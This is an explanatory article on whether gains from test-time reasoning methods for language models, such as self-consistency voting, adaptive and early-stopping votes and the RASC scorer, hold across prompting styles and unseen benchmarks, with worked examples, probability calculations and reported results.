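# Whether gains from test-time reasoning methods hold across prompting styles and out-of-distribution benchmarks

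## Test-time methods, prompting styles and unseen benchmarks

Test-time reasoning methods use extra computation while a trained language model answers a question, without changing the model's weights. The simplest has the model write out its working before it answers. Another draws many answers to the same question and takes a vote. Some methods search through partial solutions, and others reduce computation by ending a vote once the outcome looks settled.

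Researchers usually measure the gain from a test-time reasoning method on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, using a single prompt, the text given to the model. Users word their questions differently and ask about other things, so papers that propose a new method often include a short robustness check with two or three other prompts and a dataset that wasn't used to develop the method. How much this check can establish depends a good deal on which meanings of "gain", "prompt" and "unseen" the researchers use.

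### Sampling and voting

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cyclist rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model wrote the most probable next word at every point (greedy decoding), it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. When it instead drew words at random, with probable words chosen more often, it reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways. One chain computed 60 − 20 − 15, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

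Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. Suppose five chains about Henry end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 35. The 45 comes from forgetting the first stop and the 35 from adding the two distances. The method returns 25, with only two votes out of five, because the three wrong answers all differ. If all three faulty chains had made the same mistake, the method would have returned the wrong answer, and sampling more chains with the same tendencies would only have made that result more stable. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. A new prompt or a new kind of question can change how far this is true.

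Two out of five is not a majority, which is why Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "plurality voting" in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, but most papers use "majority vote".

In 2022, Wang and colleagues drew 40 reasoning chains per question, which became the usual fixed number in later work. Voting on the answers raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. More recently, Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers per question from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a model trained to reason at length, on 120 competition maths problems. A single answer was right 75.56% of the time and the vote 78.33% of the time, a difference of about three problems. The size of the gain therefore depends on more than the method, but the experiments used different models and questions, so they do not measure a decline.

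The size of the gain from voting also depends on the baseline. The 56.5% for PaLM is the accuracy of one greedy answer, and one randomly sampled answer can be less accurate. With UL2, a smaller Google model, on the AQuA set of maths questions, Wang and colleagues measured 23.6% for greedy decoding, 19.7% on average for one sampled chain and 26.9% for the vote over 40 chains. The vote gains 3.3 points over greedy decoding and 7.2 points over one sampled chain.

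### Stopping the vote early

Forty answers are more than an easy question needs. If nine of the first ten chains about Henry end in 25, the other thirty are unlikely to change the result. A stopping rule checks the answers as they come in and ends the sampling when further answers seem unnecessary.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every answer whether to stop sampling. It uses the counts so far to estimate the probability that the current leader would be the most common answer if sampling continued indefinitely. Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%, or at 40 answers. It therefore stops sooner on a question whose first ten answers split 8, 1 and 1 than on one whose answers split 4, 4 and 2, because the larger lead gives a higher probability.

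Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Escape Sky-High Cost*) uses a cruder stopping test. It samples answers in consecutive windows, usually of five, and stops at the first window in which all the answers are the same. If no window is unanimous, it draws the full number of samples and takes an ordinary vote.

If every chain after the first five answers about Henry ends in 25, the first window is not unanimous but the second is, so Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops after ten answers. Adaptive-Consistency stops after nine, when 25 has six votes and every other answer has one. Both rules look for signs that the vote has settled and have no access to the correct answer, so they can stop on a wrong one.

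### Three ways to put the same question

Robustness checks most often compare zero-shot, few-shot and least-to-most prompting. Here is the cyclist's question in each style, with an invented example about pens where the style needs one.

| Style | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Henry rides 60 miles. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Let's think step by step. |
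| Few-shot | A red box holds 5 pens and a blue box holds 2 more than that. How many pens are there? The blue box holds 5 + 2 = 7. Both hold 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. *Then the question about Henry.* |
| Least-to-most | A red box holds 5 pens and a blue box holds 2 more than that. How many pens are there? Sub-questions: How many are in the blue box? How many are in both? The blue box holds 5 + 2 = 7. Both hold 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12. *Then the question about Henry.* |

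The closing phrase of the zero-shot prompt comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Adding it raised a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Using eight worked examples instead raised accuracy to 48.7%, but someone has to write the examples, and accuracy fell when they were of a different type from the question. A few-shot prompt is therefore partly fitted to a benchmark before testing begins.

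*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting as a chain of separate calls to the model, not just a way of wording a question. For the Henry problem, the first call would return two sub-questions: where is the second stop, and how far is it from the first? The next call would return "mile 45". The last call would receive that answer and the original question, and return 25. For GSM8K, though, Zhou and colleagues merged the stages into one prompt much like the one in the table, while noting that separate prompts might do better.

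Later tests of least-to-most prompting tend to use the merged form. *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single prompt, and *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats least-to-most as a non-iterative strategy, with sampling and voting exactly as for plain chain of thought. These results are for a prompt that requests sub-questions and do not necessarily extend to the chain of calls, where an early mistake passes into every later call and one "sample" takes several requests.

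Comparisons of prompting styles are also harder to interpret when the prompts differ in more than style. Zhou and colleagues made their chain-of-thought prompt for GSM8K by deleting the decomposition from the least-to-most prompt, so their comparison isolates the effect of decomposition. Including it raised accuracy slightly overall, from 60.87% to 62.39%, and more on problems that need at least five steps, from 39.07% to 45.23%. The prompts of Wan and colleagues contain no worked examples for zero-shot, two for few-shot and one for least-to-most, and their instructions also differ. They are a fair sample of how people write prompts, but comparing them cannot show which of these differences changed accuracy.

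### What a benchmark can be unseen by

An out-of-distribution benchmark is a test set that differs in kind from the data used to train or tune either the language model or a small part of the test-time method. The evidence is very different in the two cases.

Many developers do not publish their models' training data, so outsiders cannot know whether it included a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. They can make overlap less likely by using questions written after training ended. But those questions may not be of a new kind, since this year's competition problems may look a lot like last year's.

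Unseen benchmarks are easier to identify for a method with its own small trained part. RASC, a method by Wan and colleagues, includes a scorer that rates each sampled answer on simple features, such as the length of its reasoning and whether it matches earlier answers. Sampling stops once five answers have scored above a threshold. The researchers trained the scorer, a logistic regression, on answers labelled right or wrong. Because they know which datasets those answers came from, they could choose different ones for testing. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks.

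These sets were new to the scorer, except possibly for part of BIG-bench. RASC's main evaluation includes Date Understanding, which Kojima and colleagues list as a BIG-bench task, so BIG-bench is wholly unseen only if the test leaves out such shared tasks. The experiment does not address whether the sets were new to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language model in that test.

Adaptive-Consistency and Early-Stopping Self-Consistency have no trained scorer, but they do have settings chosen by hand, a 95% threshold for the first and a window of five for the second. When Aggarwal and colleagues compared alternative stopping rules, they tuned the thresholds on GSM8K training questions and kept them for all the other datasets. Those datasets are therefore unseen in the weaker sense that the thresholds were not tuned on them.

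Wang and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in a third sense, for tests whose items are longer than the examples in the prompt, regardless of the training data. Their prompt examples join the last letters of two words, while the test items have four words.

Robustness checks often use implicit reasoning questions as their unseen questions. The wording of these questions does not state the steps needed to answer them. The standard example is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer it, a model must know when Aristotle lived and roughly when laptops appeared, and think to compare the two. The question about Henry, by contrast, supplies every number needed to answer it. Zhou and colleagues report that a prompt demonstrating how to break up maths problems does not help a model break up questions like the one about Aristotle.

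"Implicit" in "implicit reasoning question" describes the question, though the term is easily confused with reasoning that a model does internally without writing it down. A model can answer the Aristotle question with a fully written chain of thought, including dates, and it can answer the question about Henry with only a number, without writing down the computation behind it. Kojima and colleagues measured 10.4% on GSM8K before they added their phrase, using prompts that asked for the answer directly, without written reasoning, even though the questions stated their facts explicitly.

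### Three claims inside "the gain holds"

When researchers write that a method's gain holds under a new prompt or on a new dataset, they may mean that the method still beats a single answer, that it still matches the accuracy of the full vote, or, for a stopping rule, that it still saves samples. Some results from Early-Stopping Self-Consistency show that each of these can be true while another is false.

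| Model and questions | One answer | Full vote | Early-stopped vote | Average answers drawn | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 75.83% | 85.69% | 85.67% | 14.65 of 40 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-2 7B, MATH | 5.09% | 7.68% | 7.68% | 62.48 of 64 | Li and colleagues |
| Vicuna-13B, commonsense questions | 50.1% | 55.9% | 50.5% | 20.89 of 40 | Wan and colleagues |

All three models date from 2023, so the figures matter here for their pattern. All three claims hold for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MATH, a set of much harder problems, Llama-2 keeps the whole accuracy gain but draws almost as many answers as the full vote, because its answers vary so much that a window of eight (the size used for this benchmark) is hardly ever unanimous. With Vicuna, the rule halves the number of answers but loses nearly all of the gain from voting. Adaptive-Consistency drew about as many answers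 as the rule in the same test, 19.92, and kept the full vote's 55.9%, so a saving of that size was possible without losing accuracy.

Almost any vote will beat a single answer, so that claim is the easiest to satisfy. Li and colleagues therefore also tested plain self-consistency with the same average number of answers as the stopping rule used. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, this baseline used about 15 answers per question and reached 84.82%, which is 8.99 points above a single answer. Early stopping beat a single answer by 9.84 points. It gained the extra 0.85 points by sampling few answers for easy questions and many for hard ones.

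### How much of a difference is chance

Small tests and differences of a point or two are common in this literature. For example, Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 random GSM8K questions with a zero-shot prompt. The full vote was correct on 69 questions and Early-Stopping Self-Consistency on 67. With so few questions, it is unclear whether stopping early reduced accuracy.

Another 100 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 4.6 points for 69% on 100 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, here from 60% to 78%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. A gap of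 two points is small compared with the width of this interval.

A paired comparison is the right way to judge the gap, rather than the intervals for the two separate scores, because both methods answered the same questions. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't show which method is better. Scores of 69 and 67 could arise because early stopping lost two questions and won none, or because it lost twelve and won ten. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second.

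Neither split would show that early stopping is worse. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, a split of two against none would be unsurprising, since two tosses land on the same side half the time. With twelve against ten, the true loss could still be as large as 11 points. With two against none, the limit is about 5, though this figure is rough because the formula is unreliable for so few disagreements. Judging whether a stopping rule matches the full vote requires this limit, which can't be calculated from two overall accuracies alone.

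Sampling adds a second source of chance, because the same model can answer the same questions differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues repeated their 40-sample vote ten times and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of at most half a point. That figure covers variation from sampling answers but not from the choice of benchmark questions. Conversely, Hariri and colleagues note that an interval calculated by reshuffling the questions while keeping the recorded answers fixed omits the variation from sampling new answers.

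## What probability theory predicts when the prompt or dataset changes

The usual mathematical model of voting assumes that, for one question and one prompt, a language model's chain of thought ends in each possible answer with some fixed probability, and that repeated samples are independent. For Henry's question, the language model might answer 25 half of the time, 40 a third of the time and other distances the rest of the time. Voting estimates the most probable answer, known as the mode, so with many samples it helps only where the mode is correct.

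A new prompt changes the probabilities for every question, and a new dataset has different questions with their own probabilities. Probability theory can't predict these changes, but it shows which features of the probabilities determine whether a gain persists.

### More votes on one question

Liu and colleagues work out how the vote's accuracy on a question changes as the number of samples grows. They call a question easy when the correct answer is the single most likely one. In that case, accuracy never falls with an extra sample and tends to 100%. A question is hard when a wrong answer is the most likely, and accuracy then tends to zero. It is moderate when the correct answer ties for first place, and the vote then ends up as a random choice among the tied answers. These labels depend on the prompt, so the same question can be easy under one prompt and hard under another.

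On hard questions, voting can raise accuracy before lowering it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over answers so rare that none comes up twice. Accuracy rises from 0.400 with one sample to 0.415 with three and 0.447 with five, because voting over a few samples mostly eliminates the rare answers. With 40 samples, it falls to about 0.37. A robustness check on questions like this would tend to show a gain with five samples and a loss with 40.

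### Two prompts that trade places

Liu and colleagues use a GSM8K question with three possible answers to illustrate the effect of a prompt. Prompt A is an instruction to name the relevant principles before solving the problem, and prompt B is plain chain of thought. The column headings give the probability of each answer, with the correct answer first.

| Votes | Prompt A (0.64, 0.35, 0.01) | Prompt B (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
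|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.769 |

Each three-vote figure is the sum of two parts. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, at least two of the three are correct with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If all three samples differ, a random tie-break picks the correct answer one time in three, which adds 2*pqr*, where *q* and *r* are the probabilities of the two wrong answers. The two parts are 0.705 and 0.004 for prompt A, and 0.648 and 0.048 for prompt B. Prompt B gets much more from ties because its wrong samples are split more evenly between the two wrong answers.

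With five votes, the split matters enough to put B ahead. Both prompts approach 100% accuracy as votes are added, but B does so faster. Once there are many votes, each further vote multiplies the chance of a wrong result by roughly 1 − (√*p* − √*q*)², where *q* is now the probability of the most likely wrong answer. This factor is 0.957 for prompt A and 0.893 for prompt B. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives the rate exactly.

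Liu and colleagues also give a general condition under which one prompt overtakes another. The overtaking prompt needs a larger gap between the correct answer and its strongest rival, and a smaller combined variance for their two vote counts. The variance formula treats the counts as independent, even though a vote for one answer cannot go to the other. The condition orders the pair in the table correctly but can fail when two prompts are close, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb. For example, it ranks (0.7, 0.3) above (0.655, 0.265, 0.08) when the number of votes is very large, but the exact rates, 0.917 and 0.913 (lower is better), give the opposite order.

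A prompt can also change which answer is most likely, and voting can then reverse the ranking of two prompts. In another of their illustrations, least-to-most prompting gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a wrong one with probability 0.5, while plain chain of thought gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and no wrong answer with probability above 0.2. Least-to-most is ten percentage points more accurate on a single sample, but with enough votes it is almost always wrong, while chain of thought is almost always right. The prompt that is more accurate on a single sample may therefore be less accurate under a 40-sample vote, and their experiments contain many such reversals.

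### How gains cancel across a dataset

Benchmark accuracy is an average over questions, so gains on some can hide losses on others. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.6, a majority vote over five answers raises that to 0.683. If the probability is 0.4, the same vote lowers it to 0.317. On an even mix of the two, average accuracy is 50% before and after the vote. With forty answers, the two probabilities become about 0.90 and 0.10, and the average is still 50%.

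Whether majority voting raises average accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question of one type correctly and a 0.4 chance for each of the rest. If 70% of the questions are of the first type, a majority vote over five independent answers raises average accuracy from 54% to 57.3%. If only 40% are, the vote lowers it from 48% to 46.3%. A researcher who moved from the first dataset to the second would report that the gain had disappeared, even though the method and the model's behaviour on each type of question were the same.

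Single-answer accuracy doesn't determine the gain from majority voting. A model that scores 60% on a yes/no benchmark might have a 0.6 chance of being right on every question, in which case its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. Or it might always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others, in which case voting changes nothing. Telling these cases apart takes several samples per question.

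On real benchmarks, a model's most likely answer, or mode, is often wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, drew nine answers to each question in MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. Nine samples can't identify the mode when two answers are almost equally likely, so more samples would reverse some of these results. A reversal is less likely where a wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes, which happened on 6.2% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B.

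*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) directly measures the gains and losses from voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples per question lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2024. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

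The percentages of questions harmed overstate the damage because Bahuguna counts any decrease. A question that a model gets right one time in fifty falls to about zero under voting, a drop of only two points. But some changes are large. Qwen lost 47 points on its worst question and gained as much as 66 on a few others. The average gain of under three points is a poor summary of these changes, and it could turn negative on a benchmark with slightly more questions that voting harms.

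### Yes/no questions and open answers

If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, voting can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how the other 0.6 is divided among wrong answers. On a yes/no question, one wrong answer has all of it, and five votes lower accuracy to 0.317. If six wrong answers have 0.1 each, five votes raise accuracy to 0.596, and further votes move it towards 1.

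On a yes/no benchmark such as StrategyQA, voting helps only on questions the model gets right more than half of the time. On an open-answer maths problem, like those in GSM8K, the correct answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer. Switching from GSM8K to StrategyQA changes this threshold as well as the subject matter, so a smaller voting gain on StrategyQA would not by itself show that the method handles commonsense reasoning badly.

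A new prompt can likewise shrink the gain from voting, without changing single-answer accuracy, if it leads faulty reasoning chains to the same wrong answer more often. Liu and colleagues speculate that elaborate prompts tend to do this because instructions about how to reason leave less room for different kinds of error.

### When Adaptive-Consistency stops

The same model of independent draws predicts how many samples a stopping rule will use. In their main experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues use a two-answer form of Adaptive-Consistency, which compares the leading answer with the runner-up and ignores votes for other answers. Let θ be the leader's share of the two answers' combined probability. The calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *v*₁ votes for the leader and *v*₂ for the runner-up, θ follows a Beta(*v*₁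 + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^*v*₁ × (1 − θ)^*v*₂. The rule stops sampling when the probability that θ is above 0.5 exceeds 0.95. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) states the rule in this form.

After four votes to none, the density is proportional to θ⁴, and the probability that θ is above 0.5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.969. After three votes to none, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.938, just short of the threshold.

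| Leader's votes to runner-up's | Probability that θ is above 0.5 | Stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.938 | No |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | Yes |
| 5–1 | 0.938 | No |
| 6–1 | 0.965 | Yes |
| 7–2 | 0.945 | No |
| 8–2 | 0.967 | Yes |

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, its first four samples all agree on that answer with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Sampling therefore stops after four samples, the minimum, in about two runs out of three, whether the answer is right or wrong. Because the stopping point depends on agreement and not correctness, a model saves as many samples on a benchmark where it repeats the same mistakes as on one where it repeats the same correct answers.

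How closely agreement tracks correctness is an empirical question, and the evidence differs by benchmark. On MATH-500, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that models' answers were more concentrated on problems the benchmark labels as easier. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that, among the questions with the highest agreement, the most frequent answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama was more accurate on the questions with the least agreement. The two studies used different models as well as different questions, and Llama was close to guessing at every level of agreement. Still, researchers who see agreement track correctness on a maths set can't assume it will on an unseen science set.

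The 95% threshold limits the average error across questions, not the error on each one, and it holds when the questions' values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If yes and no are equally likely, the first four samples agree one time in eight, and the rule stops on an arbitrary answer. If the split is 0.6 to 0.4, the rule stops on the less likely answer in 2.6% of runs after four samples and in 4.5% of runs within the first twelve, and this share keeps rising with further samples. A dataset full of questions with close splits would therefore produce more than 5% premature stops.

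Stopping a vote prematurely doesn't always lower accuracy. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the correct answer has a better chance of winning if the vote stops early than if it runs in full. These accidental successes offset some of the losses on other questions, and a stopping rule can match the full vote's overall accuracy while returning different answers to many questions.

### Where the assumptions hold

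These predictions assume independent samples. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) point out in *Realized versus Population Reliability* that this assumption is sound for separate samples from one fixed prompt. It fails when several chains continue from the same partial solution, as in tree search. A mistake in the shared part then affects every continuation, so forty agreeing answers may provide little more evidence than one.

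Independence also fails when researchers pool answers from many questions to estimate a benchmark average, because two answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. If ρ is the resulting correlation, *n* answers to one question carry as much information about the average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) answers to separate questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured ρ with Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring each answer by whether it matched the model's most common answer in an earlier pilot sample. They found 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. At those values, forty answers to one question carry about as much information as two answers to separate questions. They measured agreement with the most common answer, not accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy because questions differ in difficulty. Extra samples on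 the same few questions therefore do little to show how a method performs on a new dataset.

The theory also assumes a fixed way of reading the final answer from the model's text. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.5, but the model writes it as "1/2" half of the time and as "0.5" the other half, while a wrong answer has probability 0.3. A parser that treats the two forms as different answers gives each a probability of 0.25, so the wrong answer becomes the mode. New prompts often change the format of answers, so an apparent loss of the voting gain may come from the parser. Li and Long therefore treat the prompt, parser and tie-breaking rule as parts of the "recipe" under test, and they store the raw text so that a later change of parser can't alter the results unnoticed.

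Samples without a readable answer also need a rule. Bahuguna drops them before the vote, which makes little difference when the parser can read 99% of the answers. If a prompt often produces unreadable answers, the vote would cover only the chains with readable ones, which may be right more or less often than the rest.

### What the guarantees cover

Since 2025, several groups have developed stopping rules with a proven limit on their error rate. Most define an error as returning an answer other than the model's mode, its most likely answer. *ConSol* (2025), for instance, adapts a classical sequential test to find the mode and stop early.

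Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give a simple bound for a vote of fixed size. If *k* is the number of possible answers and *d* is the gap in probability between the two most likely ones, then (2/*d*²) × ln((*k* − 1)/ε) samples are enough for the vote to miss the most likely answer with probability at most ε. With ε at 5%, the bound is 88 samples for prompt A in the example of Liu and colleagues and 47 for prompt B. The bound is cautious, so fewer may be enough. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, can be used without knowing the gap. In its basic form, it stops sampling once the leading answer is reliably ahead of both the runner-up and all the remaining answers combined. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the second condition would be met only by chance, because the five wrong answers behind the runner-up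 add up to 0.5.

The procedure in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. The user names a target answer before sampling starts, and sampling stops when the target is reliably ahead of its closest observed rival and common enough that no unseen answer could be more likely. The procedure doesn't need a list of possible answers, so it suits open questions. *CITE* describes its guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness".

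Any rule that uses only final answers needs more samples when the top two answers have similar probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best achievable rate. For a small error limit ε, the expected number of samples is about ln(1/ε) divided by *p* ln(2*p*/(*p* + *q*)) + *q* ln(2*q*/(*p* + *q*)), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the top two answers. When the gap between them is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples. The formula gives nearly five times as many samples for a yes/no question split 0.6 to 0.4 as for the open question, where the top answer has probability 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. A change of answer format can therefore reduce the number of samples saved even if the model gives the correct answer more often.

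*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) shows that prior knowledge can reduce the number of samples needed. If a question has two possible answers and the more likely one is known to have probability 0.9, a lead of two votes is enough for 95% confidence. But if the true probability is 0.6, stopping at a lead of two returns the less likely answer 31% of the time. Such knowledge comes from earlier questions, which a new dataset may not resemble.

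Guarantees for single questions also don't amount to a guarantee for a whole benchmark. In the AIME experiment of Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, the model's top answer from the pilot made up only about 42% of the later samples on average, yet 24% of the questions passed a standard certificate for having a reliable top answer. Those certificates can be valid for the individual questions, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer to AIME questions.

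A guarantee about correct answers requires questions with known answers. Li and Long use such questions to set an upper limit on a recipe's error rate. The limit remains valid after researchers compare many recipes on the same labelled questions, provided that they listed the recipes beforehand. For GPT-4.1 mini with five votes on GSM8K, the error rate was 3.9% on the 659 labelled questions and the guaranteed limit was 10.9%. The proof assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and a prompt outside the original list must be tested on fresh questions. The 10.9% limit therefore doesn't apply to StrategyQA, or to GSM8K with an unlisted prompt.

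## Robustness checks run by the authors of a method

Theory can't predict how a model's answers will change under a new prompt, so researchers have to measure it. The people who propose a method usually make the first measurements, in a robustness check near the end of their paper. They also choose the prompts, datasets and baselines, and those choices determine which failures the check could reveal.

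### Checks on voting and early stopping, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency under several prompts on GSM8K, using PaLM and the smaller Google model LaMDA. In one test, they replaced the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones but left the final answers correct. In another, they wrote the reasoning as equations without words.

| Model | Prompt | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 | Gain in points |
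|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Worked examples, first set | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| PaLM | Worked examples, second set | 54.6% | 72.1% | 17.5 |
| PaLM | Worked examples, third set | 54.0% | 70.4% | 16.4 |
| PaLM | Zero-shot | 43.0% | 69.2% | 26.2 |
| LaMDA | Worked examples, first set | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| LaMDA | Examples with random numbers | 14.9% | 23.4% | 8.5 |
| LaMDA | Examples with equations only | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.5 |

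Voting beat one greedy answer under every prompt, but the size of the gain varied a lot. With PaLM, the gain was fairly stable across three sets of worked examples and almost 50% larger with no examples. Voting also made the choice of prompt less important. The first set of examples beat the zero-shot prompt by 13.5 points with one greedy answer and by 5.2 points with a vote over 40 answers.

Wang and colleagues say the gain with equations was small because equations are short, which leaves less room for varied reasoning. LaMDA's accuracy of only 5% with this prompt may also have limited the gain, since the correct answer was probably rarely the one it gave most often.

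The choice of baseline also matters when a prompt makes the model less accurate. On e-SNLI and RTE, which test whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was less accurate with a chain of thought than when it answered directly (81.0% against 85.8% on e-SNLI, and 79.1% against 84.8% on RTE). Voting over chains of thought raised accuracy to 88.4% and 86.3%. Most of this gain recovered accuracy that the chain-of-thought prompt had lost, since voting was more than seven points better than one chain of thought on both tests but only 2.6 and 1.5 points better than one direct answer.

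On the last-letter task, which had longer test items, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.8%, but LaMDA stayed at 8.2% and UL2 at zero.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Consistency on 17 datasets, 13 for reasoning and four for programming, but did not vary the prompting style. On StrategyQA with code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, a majority vote over the full set of samples was right 79.0% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency was right 78.8% of the time with 3.4 times fewer samples.

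The three models and 13 reasoning datasets give 39 such comparisons. Accuracy fell in 16, rose in eight and stayed the same in 15, and the largest loss was 0.8 points. The number of samples varied much more, from an average of 5.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Boolean Expressions, a set of true-or-false logic questions, to 33.8 for Vicuna-13B on Ruin Names, a multiple-choice set. It is reasonable to expect Adaptive-Consistency to stay close to the full vote's accuracy on another dataset of this kind, but not to expect any particular reduction in samples.

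Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy differences were statistically significant, using three runs of each method. They concluded that the differences were insignificant, with *p*-values averaging 0.50, but three runs are too few for that to mean much. The 39 comparisons are better evidence, because a serious loss of accuracy would probably have appeared in at least some of them. However, the results don't include accuracy for a single answer, so the gain over one can't be measured.

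Li and colleagues tested Early-Stopping Self-Consistency with five different sets of worked examples on GSM8K. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the early-stopping rule stayed within 0.02 points of the full vote for every set and drew between 14.5 and 15.6 samples on average. These prompts all have the same style, so the result mainly shows that the choice of examples matters little. Li and colleagues also tried a zero-shot prompt, and the rule again used fewer samples than the full vote.

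### How RASC scores and stops

Wan and colleagues tested the robustness of RASC, the method with a trained scorer, first with three prompting styles on GSM8K and then on unseen datasets. How much the results show depends on the details of the stopping rule.

After each chain of thought, RASC computes ten features. Three record whether the answer matches the previous one, whether it matches any earlier one, and whether the parser failed to read it. The other seven are the length of the reasoning, its number of steps, whether the model admits a mistake, and four measures of word overlap. These four compare each step with the one before it, and the whole chain with the question, the previous chain, and all earlier chains combined. Overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

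The scorer adds a constant to a weighted sum of the features to get *z*, then converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The score is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Answers that score at least 0.5 go into a buffer, and sampling stops when the buffer holds five.

Here is how this might go for the question about Henry, with invented scores.

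| Sample | Answer | Score | Goes into the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 0.48 | No |
| 3 | 25 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 5 | 25 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 6 | 40 | 0.58 | Yes |

The sixth sample fills the buffer. RASC then takes a vote, weighting each buffered answer by its score. The scores total 2.01 for the answer 25 and 1.19 for the answer 40, so RASC returns 25, along with the reasoning from the fifth sample, which has the highest score.

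Because every buffered score is between 0.5 and 1, the weights matter only in close votes. Two high scores can outweigh three low ones (0.9 + 0.9 is more than 3 × 0.55), but one answer can't outweigh four. The result will therefore usually match an ordinary vote over the five buffered answers.

Agreement between answers also seems to provide most of the scorer's information. Wan and colleagues report that correctness has a correlation of 0.40 with matching any earlier answer and 0.37 with matching the previous one. None of the reasoning features has a correlation stronger than 0.09 in either direction. In a test on maths averaged over all models, adding the reasoning features to a scorer that used only the answer features reduced the number of samples from 10.9 to 8.2 but raised accuracy only from 55.5% to 55.8%.

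Wan and colleagues tuned the threshold and the buffer size with a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy and to using fewer samples. The accuracy score runs from 0 for the accuracy of a single sample to 1 for that of the full vote, and the sample score falls from 1 at one sample to 0 at 40. Saving five samples therefore counts as much as 5/39, or about 13%, of the accuracy gained from voting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths, where voting gained 5.6 points, that is 0.7 points. The tuning can therefore favour settings that lose a little accuracy if they save enough samples.

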